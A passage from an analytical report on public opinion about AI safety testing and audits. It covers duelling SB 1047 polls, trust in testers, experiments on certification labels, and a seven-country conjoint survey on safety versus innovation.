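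In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation also asked voters about a policy more relevant to frontier models, and 77% favored an international agency that could inspect large-scale AI projects (*Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This policy differs from a domestic audit, but the result suggests that support after a briefing isn't limited to AI programs that decide who gets a loan.

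### How two sides got opposite results on SB 1047

Interested groups wrote their own poll questions during the public fight over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required only developers that spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to make plans for preventing catastrophes. That threshold was above the estimated cost of any model known at the time, according to The American Prospect.

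In August 2024, shortly before the final votes in the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which more voters opposed the bill than supported it. Supporters had been citing polls with large majorities in favor. The questions described the bill very differently:

| Poll in 2024 | What voters read about the bill | Arguments included | Support | Oppose | Share of those taking a side |
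|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test powerful AI before release and add reasonable safeguards against catastrophes | None against | 77% | Not given | Not available |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Companies must conduct safety tests, and are liable for catastrophes if they took no appropriate precautions | Both sides | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| Bold Decision, August | A new state agency would determine how companies can develop AI, and small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | Only against | 28% | 46% | 38% |
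| AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, September | Developers must follow safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance, and a new state board would regulate them | Both sides | 62% | 25% | 71% |

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the May poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Its wording gave biological weapons and a power grid shutdown as examples of what the tests would guard against, and mentioned no drawback. Support rose to 82% after voters read more about the bill's core provisions.

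The August poll was also one-sided, but against the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full questions. Just before asking about the bill, the pollster told voters that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. In the question on the bill, the pollster warned that companies might leave the state and did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. Voters were in effect judging a law that fined startups for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and they were given no reason for it.

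State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, called this a "push poll question", designed to steer people toward an answer. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the section on financial penalties. But the claim about small startups was misleading at best, because few could spend $100 million training one model.

### What probably caused the gap

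No one tested the SB 1047 wordings on random halves of the same sample, so the polls can't show exactly how much each phrase mattered. But the July poll helps rule out two explanations.

Among voters who took a side, 80% favored creating a new agency. When AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) asked about the bill's main parts separately, 53% supported a new state division to oversee developers, 13% opposed it and 34% were unsure.

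Concern about California's economy probably doesn't explain the gap between the two polls. The July question also included the objections that the bill would push companies out of the state and hit small developers hardest, yet supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The most likely causes of the gap are that the Chamber's poll presented the fines on startups as a fact and left out the case for the bill. The July question attributed the objections to opponents and included the case for the bill.

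The September poll is the fairest of the four because the AI Policy Institute developed its questions with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who doubted the value of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Supporters made up 71% of those who took a side, close to the 75% in July and the 72% in another of the institute's polls in early August. The institute's preference for regulation therefore doesn't seem to have distorted its main question much.

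Support weakened as the September poll went on. After reading longer arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the pollster also named people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The named supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the named opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill at first, but only 50% sided with its supporters after seeing the names. The figure for Republicans fell less, from 53% to 47%. In the later questions, the pollster asked which side voters agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, so the numbers aren't fully comparable. Still, the larger fall among Democrats is consistent with some of them following Pelosi.

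A real campaign would include cues like these, as well as advertising that could be one-sided. The 62% is probably a good estimate of support in a fair debate, but it probably overstates how well a ballot measure would do against well-funded opponents.

### Are people making up their opinions on the spot?

Most people may have no real opinion about AI audits and simply react to a pollster's wording. The SB 1047 results fit this view, as does the range from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's framings of federal oversight.

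None of the surveys here measured how much people know about audits, only how much they know about AI in general. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in summer 2026, 43% of adults said they had heard, read or seen a great deal or a lot about AI, while 24% had heard little or nothing. People can be familiar with chatbots without knowing what an auditor can check, so knowledge of audits is probably much lower.

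People are also less certain about a particular bill than about its aims. In the July SB 1047 poll, 67% supported requiring companies to test whether large models could cause catastrophic harm, and 22% were unsure. Only 47% of the same respondents wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, and 38% were unsure.

The Maryland results suggest that support does not come mainly from ignorance, because the groups that seemed better informed were more supportive. In 2025, 93% of people with a postgraduate education favored the required test, compared with 75% of those with a high school education or less. Independents had heard the least about AI and were also the least supportive, at 63%. Education and familiarity are imperfect measures of knowledge, and the postgraduate group was probably small, but neither result suggests that people turn against testing as they learn more.

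Support has also been stable over time. In the Maryland surveys, support for required tests changed by only 2 points in about 18 months, and support for audits of programs already in use went from 77% to 78%. The share of adults who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in early 2026 and 68% that summer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall support can stay the same across surveys even if individuals' opinions are unstable. If everyone answered at random, with a 79% chance of choosing "favor", every survey would show about 79% support, but only about 67% of people (0.79² + 0.21²) would give the same answer twice.

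Interviewing the same people again is a better test, and Annenberg did this with 1,241 adults about four months apart. It measured stability with a correlation, which is 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second and 1 if they predict them perfectly. People's views on whether AI would help or harm the country had a correlation of 0.64, about the same as their reports of how often they used AI (0.66). Random answers could not produce correlations this high. Annenberg didn't publish this figure for its question on regulation, and it didn't ask about audits.

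Total support in the Maryland surveys held steady between 2024 and 2025, but Republican support for the required test rose from 76% to 84% while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%. A Republican administration had replaced a Democratic one between the surveys. As with the White House's vetting plan, people may support testing more when their own party would oversee it. The later survey also covered all adults rather than registered voters, which may explain part of the shift.

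The skeptic is probably right that people don't have firm opinions on details such as which agency should be in charge or how long a test may take. The general preference for testing dangerous products before people use them seems much firmer. People probably don't need to learn about AI audits to have that preference, since they already live with similar rules for medicines.

### Do people vote on it?

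Few voters seem to treat AI as their main concern. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in its August 2024 release on SB 1047 that AI was less prominent than other political issues. That was still true at the November 2026 midterms. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's pre-election survey (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

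In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

AI does seem to be rising as an issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. This is compatible with the other polls, because AI can outrank those three issues and still come well behind the cost of living.

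Data center construction was the part of AI policy that clearly mattered to voters in 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. A data center can affect people's neighborhoods, while an audit takes place out of sight, so voters who punish a candidate for supporting a local data center may not care how that candidate votes on testing.

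The best experiment on AI and voting also doesn't cover testing. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, with large samples in six states. Each respondent considered a candidate for their district with a randomly assigned party, Republican or Democratic, and one of three randomly assigned positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for data center power. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

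Backing liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states, including among Trump voters, but not in other states.

These effects on what people said are real, but they may not carry over to how people vote. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt". Respondents learned only a candidate's party and one position on AI, while real voters also weigh prices, healthcare and the president. In July 2026, 64% of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote for or against Trump. Protecting children is also an unusually sympathetic cause, so a candidate who backed audits of frontier models would probably gain less.

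The July 2024 poll on SB 1047 asked about a law much closer to an audit requirement. In that poll, 38% of Californians said they would be more likely to vote for their state representative if that person supported the bill, 16% said less likely and 47% said it would make no difference. The poll also found that 52% wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill and 14% wanted him to veto it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 (Brookings, 2024).

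## Whom do people trust to test AI, and does a passed audit make them trust the system?

Americans would rather have independent experts test AI than leave it to the government or the companies that build it. But when Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or a particular AI company more to judge a model's safety, over half chose neither. Experiments have had mixed results on whether certification makes people trust an AI system more. In medicine, approval from a well-known body increases trust, but in one experiment, details about the checking process made little difference to patients.

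### Who should run the tests

In the 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 72% of adults said independent experts should conduct safety tests before companies release AI systems, 48% said the government should, and 37% said "each company" should. These figures add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester. At least 20% (72 + 48 − 100) must have chosen both independent experts and the government.

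Only 16% of the same adults said each company should be allowed to write its own rules, less than half the share who wanted companies to run tests. People may accept a company's tests as one check among several but object to it writing its own rules because it could then avoid being checked at all.

Gallup didn't say who the independent experts would be. Respondents probably imagined skilled people with no stake in the result. Support for a real auditor could be well below 72% if its contract gave the developer the kind of influence that Brundage and colleagues found.

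In June 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to judge the model's safety. More people chose the government (30%) than Anthropic (14%), but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Among those who picked a side, 68% chose the government.

Respondents who distrusted both couldn't say so, and some of them probably chose "not familiar enough". The survey also didn't offer an independent expert as an answer. So the 30% and Gallup's 48% don't conflict. Gallup asked who should test AI in general, and Verasight asked people to take a side in a dispute that many hadn't followed.

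Republicans were the most likely to trust the government over Anthropic, by 38% to 9%. Among everyone else, the share who trusted the government more must therefore have been below 30%, and the share who trusted Anthropic more must have been above 14%. According to Verasight, Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic. When asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. Among all adults, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. The parties may have differed more on the first question because it concerned a dispute with the Trump administration.

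Vigers and Lall don't break down the question about testers by party, so it isn't clear whether Democrats and Republicans differ on independent experts. Verasight found that about nine in ten people in each party supported required independent review, which suggests that any difference is small.

Many people are also suspicious when companies propose rules for themselves. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought these proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favoring established players and blocking competition, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33% weren't sure. In a survey by Anthropic, itself an AI company, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

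Young adults seemed the most cynical. Among those under 30, 53% said the proposals mainly benefit companies, compared with 39% of those 65 and older. But older people were also more likely to be unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures were about 71% for the younger group and 64% for the older one, so the difference in uncertainty accounts for about half of the age gap.

### Wanting a test without trusting the tester

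Many people want AI tested but don't much trust the institutions that might do it. In Verasight's survey, 81% of adults wanted the government to have the power to block a risky system, but only 30% picked the government as the more trusted judge of Anthropic's model. So at least 51% (81 + 70 − 100) wanted the government to have that power but didn't pick it as the more trusted judge.

This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks that if Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, had a serious flaw, the company's own testers would have a 40% chance of finding and reporting it. She thinks government testers would have a 50% chance. She wouldn't rely on either alone. But if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one reports the flaw is:

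1 − (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.70

She can therefore want mandatory government testing even though she expects it to miss half of all serious flaws. The benefit shrinks if both groups tend to miss the same flaws, or if the company relaxes its own testing because the government is also testing.

People can also want the government to have the final say because voters can remove its leaders, even if they don't think its staff are good at evaluating AI. The surveys don't separate trust in a tester's competence from trust in its honesty or accountability, so they offer limited guidance on how to design an audit. A tester that lacks skill needs better staff and more access, while one that people suspect of bias needs different funding or someone to check its work.

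Learning more about AI may not make people trust it more. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found in June that 68% of adults considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, but trust in it was low and largely unchanged.

### Does certification raise trust?

An audit report is usually too technical for the public, so researchers have mostly tested certification labels, which tell people that a system has met some standard. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults for an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated how much they would trust each system from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about a real Swiss label, which auditors award after checking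 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned the label.

With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes systems, such as AI used for job applications or diagnoses, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, such as AI used for playlists. People still trusted labeled high-stakes systems less than unlabeled low-stakes ones.

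The study probably overstates the effect. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group that rated the systems twice without it. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Many of them may have raised their second rating to be consistent with that answer.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed this problem by assigning people at random to see a label or not. Their first two experiments concerned a fictional system called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. Among 128 people, a simple label raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Among another 232, a simple label raised trust by 1.5 to 2.1 points, and a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2 to 2.6 points.

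These are very large effects, but the researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, and the average participant was about 28. Their third experiment had a better sample of 846 people, recruited to represent the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. There, the detailed label raised trust by only about 0.8 or 0.9 points and intention to use the system by about 0.6, with similar effects for high-stakes and low-stakes systems. These effects were still sizable, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations for trust and 0.5 for intention to use.

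Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues found no such effect in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025). They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. A random quarter read about an AI adviser with no information on quality checks. Another quarter read that the AI adviser had been certified by TÜV, a German organization best known for inspecting cars. The rest read about either an AI adviser mathematically proved to work correctly or a certified human adviser.

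On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.16 without any quality information and 3.06 with the TÜV certificate. The 95% margin of error on this difference is about 0.21 points, so the certificate could plausibly have raised trust by at most 0.11 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations. An increase as large as in the British experiment is therefore very unlikely here. The evidence on behavior is weaker, because people gave the certified adviser about €2,800 more on average, but the margin of error on that figure is roughly €7,600 either way.

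### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in wording probably explain part of the conflict. In the British experiment, people read that a panel of experts had checked the labeled system, and that the label meant it met criteria "to be considered trustworthy". Tausch and colleagues instead warned people that certification did not guarantee that the adviser worked correctly. Such a caveat may remove much of a label's effect, but none of these studies tested the same certificate with and without one.

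The comparison groups also differed. The British participants who didn't see a label read that some AI systems had earned one and that theirs had not. That may have lowered their trust, which would make the label look more effective. In the German study, the comparison group read nothing about certification, so they had no reason to think anything was missing.

Simply calling a system trustworthy may do little to make people trust it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), the word "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people thought AI in cars would abuse its advantage over users. This was only one of several beliefs the researchers measured, and a description is weaker than a certificate from an outside body.

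Another explanation is the "trust tipping point" theory described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), in which a label helps moderately trustworthy systems most and does little for those at either extreme. That doesn't obviously fit the German results, though, because people rated the uncertified adviser close to the middle of the scale, where a label should work best under this theory.

### Whose approval counts

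The auditor's identity seems to matter, but mostly because some auditors are better known than others. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph, and chose between pairs of visits whose features varied at random.

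FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital system, each made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Certification by a local hospital added 8 points. If this carries over to frontier models, a respected independent auditor could reassure people as much as a regulator. But few people have heard of METR or other AI evaluators, so their audits might have less effect than the Mayo Clinic's certification.

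Good performance mattered more than any approval. People were 33 percentage points more likely to choose an AI system that outperformed specialists than one that did worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present added 18 points.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 US patients to choose between versions of a smartwatch app that detects irregular heartbeats. Information about regulatory approval made people 19 points more likely to trust a version, while an endorsement from medical experts added 7. Approval had a larger effect on people who were better at reading health information (25 points) than on others (14 points), so the effect doesn't seem to come mainly from people who struggle to understand the label.

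The same patients paid much less attention to how the checks worked. Describing the app as externally rather than internally validated, which the researchers used to indicate how widely its results apply, added less than 3 points to trust. Proactive instead of reactive auditing added 0.1 points, give or take about 2.3. Patients may not have understood these terms or seen why they mattered. Neither comparison tested an independent tester against the developer, so the experiment can't show how much patients care about a tester's independence.

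The table shows the main effects in each study. Asterisks mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Study | Sample | What varied | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to use, or on choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 Swiss adults | Ratings before and after seeing a label | +9 (high stakes) and +7 (low stakes) out of 100 | +8 and +5 out of 100 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 people, mostly in Germany | Simple label or none | +0.8 to +1.0 on a 7-point scale | +1.1 |
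| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | 232 people, mostly in Germany | Simple label or none | +1.5 to +2.1 on a 7-point scale | +2.2 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 people, mostly in the UK | Detailed label or a statement that there was none | About +0.8 to +0.9 on a 7-point scale | About +0.6 |
| Tausch and colleagues | 259 people in Germany (two of four groups) | TÜV certificate or no information | −0.1 on a 5-point scale* | +€2,800 out of €100,000* |
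| Bracic and colleagues | 3,000 US adults | FDA approval or none | Similar pattern to choice | +11 percentage points |
| Zhu and colleagues | 340 US patients | Information on regulatory approval or none | +19 percentage points | +13 percentage points |

The two medical studies may provide little evidence about trust in frontier models. Americans already know the FDA, and a patient can understand what it means for an AI system to diagnose a rash correctly. A general-purpose model has no single task to pass or fail, and an auditor may check for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, that most users will never encounter.

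These studies also mostly measured trust and use, not how dangerous people thought a system was. Zhu and colleagues came closest to measuring perceived danger in a second experiment, where patients rated one label at a time. Information about approval, performance, medical oversight or the app's added value reduced patients' doubts about the device.

### Bad news, published results and red teaming

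A system's performance can affect trust far more than a certificate does. After people had chosen how much to invest, Tausch and colleagues told a random half of them that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations lower in the group told about the loss, even though the researchers mentioned that the market had contributed to the result.

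That figure compares bad news with good news, so the effect of bad news alone is smaller. Tausch and colleagues also expected a loss to hurt the certified and mathematically verified advisers more, because people would feel that someone had broken a promise, but they found no clear sign of this. However, a bad investment isn't evidence that TÜV did its job badly. People might react much more strongly if an AI system that had passed an audit for cyber risks broke into a hospital's network.

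None of these experiments tested how people react to learning that a system failed an audit, or that it passed only after the developer fixed serious problems. None compared a certificate alone with one published alongside the auditor's findings. The large effects of performance in the medical studies suggest that published findings could matter more than the certificate, and could lower trust as well as raise it.

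These experiments also never told people that a system had been red-teamed, so they don't show whether red teaming reassures people as much as an audit does. It might even worry them, because it mainly produces a list of failures. "Testers found 40 ways to make Heron misbehave, and the company fixed them all" could suggest that the company is careful or that the product is dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving four randomly assigned groups different descriptions of Heron, with no testing, a passed audit, red teaming with no results reported, or red teaming with the 40 failures reported.

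### When a label reassures people too much

A passed audit should raise trust in a model only as much as passing lowers the chance that the model has a serious flaw. Suppose 20 out of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, and auditors never fail a sound model. A light audit that catches 30% of the flawed models stops 6 of them. The other 14 pass along with the 80 sound models, so about 15% of the models that pass (14/94) are seriously flawed. A deep audit that catches 90% stops 18, so about 2% of the models that pass (2/82) are seriously flawed.

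If both audits lead to the same label, people can't tell a 15% risk from a 2% risk, so they will probably trust some models too much and others too little. A label showing the audit's depth, such as the four assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose, could help, but only if people noticed the difference. In the smartwatch experiment, proactive and reactive auditing earned almost the same trust, which suggests that many people might not notice.

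In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, a detailed label listing requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust by about half a point more than a simple label did. The researchers treat this as a reason to put more information on labels. That is reasonable if auditors have checked each requirement, but a company could print the same list after a superficial audit, so a label can gain trust without any more checking.

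People may also think a label covers more than it does. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven understood its "security" criteria roughly as intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. Some warned that a label without information on accuracy could lead to "blind trust". Tausch and colleagues describe an older example from online shopping. The WebTrust seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it also raised shoppers' expectations of the shop's products. An audit of Heron for biological and cyber risks could similarly lead people to assume that its medical advice is accurate.

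A label can also make people feel better informed than they are. In the smartwatch study, mentioning regulatory approval doubled the odds of a higher rating for the statement that the label gave "all the information I need". In the German study, people who read that the adviser was mathematically verified felt they understood it better than people who got no quality information, although they didn't trust it more. The researchers didn't test participants' actual understanding.

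None of these studies shows that people trusted a system more than its audit justified. The systems were hypothetical, so there was no true level of safety to compare with people's trust. A better test would give everyone the same label, vary how much the auditor had checked, and ask people to estimate the chance of a serious flaw.

De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labeled system trusted an unlabeled one less and were less willing to use it. This distrust is useful if the unlabeled system failed an audit or its developer avoided one. But a law like Illinois's requires audits only of large developers, so people could lose trust in a start-up's model because the law didn't require an audit.

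## Do people in other countries answer the same way?

Most people in Britain, Germany and Australia, like most Americans, put AI safety ahead of innovation when they have to choose. The preference is much weaker in India and close to absent in China. Most of this evidence concerns the general aims of AI regulation. Outside the United States, the clearest polling on testing comes from Britain, where about eight in ten adults want AI testing to be mandatory.

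### The same choice in seven countries

A country can seem more supportive of AI safety than others just because its pollster worded the question in a way that was easier to agree with. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, two political scientists in Sweden, avoided this problem by running the same conjoint experiment in seven countries. Their paper, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reports the answers of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey firm Dynata recruited them from online panels in December 2025.

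Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features, and a computer set each one at random:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

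Participants picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A participant might have to choose between safety rules developed by technology firms and innovation rules developed by governments, which would show which feature mattered more to them.

A proposal's purpose mattered most. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a safety proposal than an innovation proposal, averaged over the other features. They favored governments over firms, and international rules over national ones, by only about 3 points each.

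The 12.5-point gap understates how often people chose safety over the other purpose, because some pairs had the same purpose. There were eight possible proposals (2 × 2 × 2), and the survey never paired a proposal with itself, so each could be paired with seven others, four of which had the other purpose. When the purposes differed, the gap was therefore about 12.5 × 7/4 ≈ 22 points, which means people chose safety by roughly 61% to 39%.

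The table applies the same calculation to each country. Asterisks mark gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Safety's share of direct contests | Governments over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | 69% | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | 68% | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | 65% | +3 | 0* |
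| South Africa | +14 | 62% | −3* | +7 |
| Brazil | +9 | 58% | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3* | 53% | +2* | +5 |
| China | +1* | 51% | +10 | −4 |

The American figure of 65% is within the 60% to 81% range found in national polls that made Americans choose between safety and either innovation or competition with China. Britons and Germans seem to favor safety somewhat more than Americans do. The British gap is 5.4 points larger than the American one, give or take about 2.8 points.

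People preferred governments to firms in only four countries (China, Germany, the UK and the US). Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. The public in such countries might therefore not see a government auditor as an improvement on a private one.

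The preference for safety was also fairly mild. Safety proposals averaged about 4.7 out of 7, and innovation proposals about 4.5. Many people who chose safety evidently didn't mind the alternative.

### Why China and India stand out

The study's main text describes India's preference for safety as modest and China's as not statistically significant. But according to the supplement, both fall just short of significance. Without the survey weights, both are significant.

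China's estimate has a 95% range of about −0.1 to 2.7 points, so any preference for safety there is small. India's could be larger, because its range runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. That range is wider mainly because the sample included few people with little education, and some of them count about 17 times as much as an average respondent.

Careless answers may also have shrunk the Indian gap. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed an attention check that required selecting "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. People who click at random push every gap toward zero. Careless answers can't explain the Chinese result, because 69% of Chinese respondents passed, compared with 57% of Americans.

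Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They preferred governments to firms as the regulator by 10 points, but were almost indifferent to whether the aim was safety or innovation. A poll that asked only about support for regulation would therefore have ranked China first, although it ranks last on the choice between safety and innovation.

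Optimism about AI may explain part of this. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and across all seven countries people who saw it as a risk favored safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg also suggest that people in China and India care more about technology-driven growth. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to choose firms over the government in any survey, which would inflate the 10-point gap.

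### Weaker support among the well-off

The researchers also compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with all three. If the gap among people with none was close to the overall 12.5 points, it was about 4 points among those with all three. People with all three also preferred governments over firms more strongly, by 8.6 points.

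Part of this difference may be a difference between countries. The comparison pooled all seven, and people with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% in Britain, Germany and the US. The high-income group could therefore include many people from India and China, where people cared least about safety. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating within each country.

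Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences, and people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI favored safety about as much as those who didn't.

### What a preference for safety leaves open

The experiment didn't cover audits, releases or delays. It also didn't include any statement that a safety proposal would slow innovation, so people could choose safety without expecting to give anything up. In this respect it resembles the Fox News question in which Americans ranked the public interest and innovation.

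The AI systems in these three settings also differ somewhat from frontier models. But the preference for safety was similar in each setting, at 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare. This suggests that people apply a general principle, which they might well extend to chatbots and other general-purpose systems.

### British polls on testing and audits

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favors stronger AI regulation, asked the British question closest to one about delaying a release. In its September 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults, 89% agreed that AI products should stay off the market "until they are proved to be safe", even if that slowed things down (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*).

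Unlike most American questions about slower development, this one was about delaying the release itself. But it didn't specify how long the delay would be, and no audit can meet the standard of "proved to be safe". It also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to inflate support. In the same poll, 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if that meant lighter rules. At least 27% (89 + 38 − 100) must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have wanted strict checks before release but light rules otherwise, while others probably just tended to agree with any statement.

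The poll also found 82% support for mandatory safety testing, 7 points lower than for the question that mentioned a slowdown. The slowdown can't have made the policy more popular, so the difference probably comes from the phrase "until they are proved to be safe", which gives people a reason to wait.

Two other British polls asked about testing without mentioning a drawback and found similar support. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute. Savanta (2026) polled 2,204 adults in March for the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to stop the spread of child sexual abuse images. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that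 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products. Both organizations want mandatory testing, but their results are close to each other and within the American range of 65% to 89%.

Only one of these British questions mentioned audits. It asked whether the government should be able to "investigate, audit, and, if necessary, halt" risky AI systems from major technology firms, or whether Britain should trust leading AI companies to "manage safety voluntarily", to keep bureaucracy from slowing innovation. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that 78% chose government powers, about 10% chose trusting companies, and 11% were unsure. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025.

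Among Britons who took a side, 89% wanted the government to have these powers. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 75% of American voters who took a side preferred required review to voluntary review. The 14-point gap doesn't show that Britons are keener on audits, because the British question made voluntary safety sound less attractive by asking people to "trust" AI companies. A power to audit is also weaker than a duty to audit every model before release, since the government could use it rarely, or only after something had gone wrong.

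Like Americans, Britons tend to want official checks on AI without having much trust in the government. In Stone's survey, 80% had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI, and 78% wanted it to have the power to audit and halt systems, so at least 58% held both views. Independent regulators were the most popular institutions in the survey, with a net favorability rating of +26. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had a net rating of −8, but 54% had no opinion of it. Most of the people who told ControlAI's pollster that they wanted the institute to test models were probably endorsing official testing in general.

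Polls by opponents of heavy regulation produce different results. One comes from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank based in Washington. Its *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) found that 43% of Britons wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. It also found that 56% thought policymakers should be cautious about creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences.

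Among those who took a side on speed, only 52% chose to move responsibly, far below the 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll a year later. People may have become more cautious in between. But ITIF's question also included a benefit of speed, and it didn't ask whether people would release a product before anyone had shown it was safe. "Moving responsibly" also doesn't necessarily mean more regulation. Britons' preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment (69% in direct comparisons) falls between the two results, and is probably the better guide because the options were worded more evenly.

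NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey with a stronger sample, drawn from a probability-based panel. Of the 3,513 people who took part, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). This measures comfort rather than support for mandatory tests, since someone could want the tests and still feel uneasy about AI that had passed them.

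### Australians and the middle option

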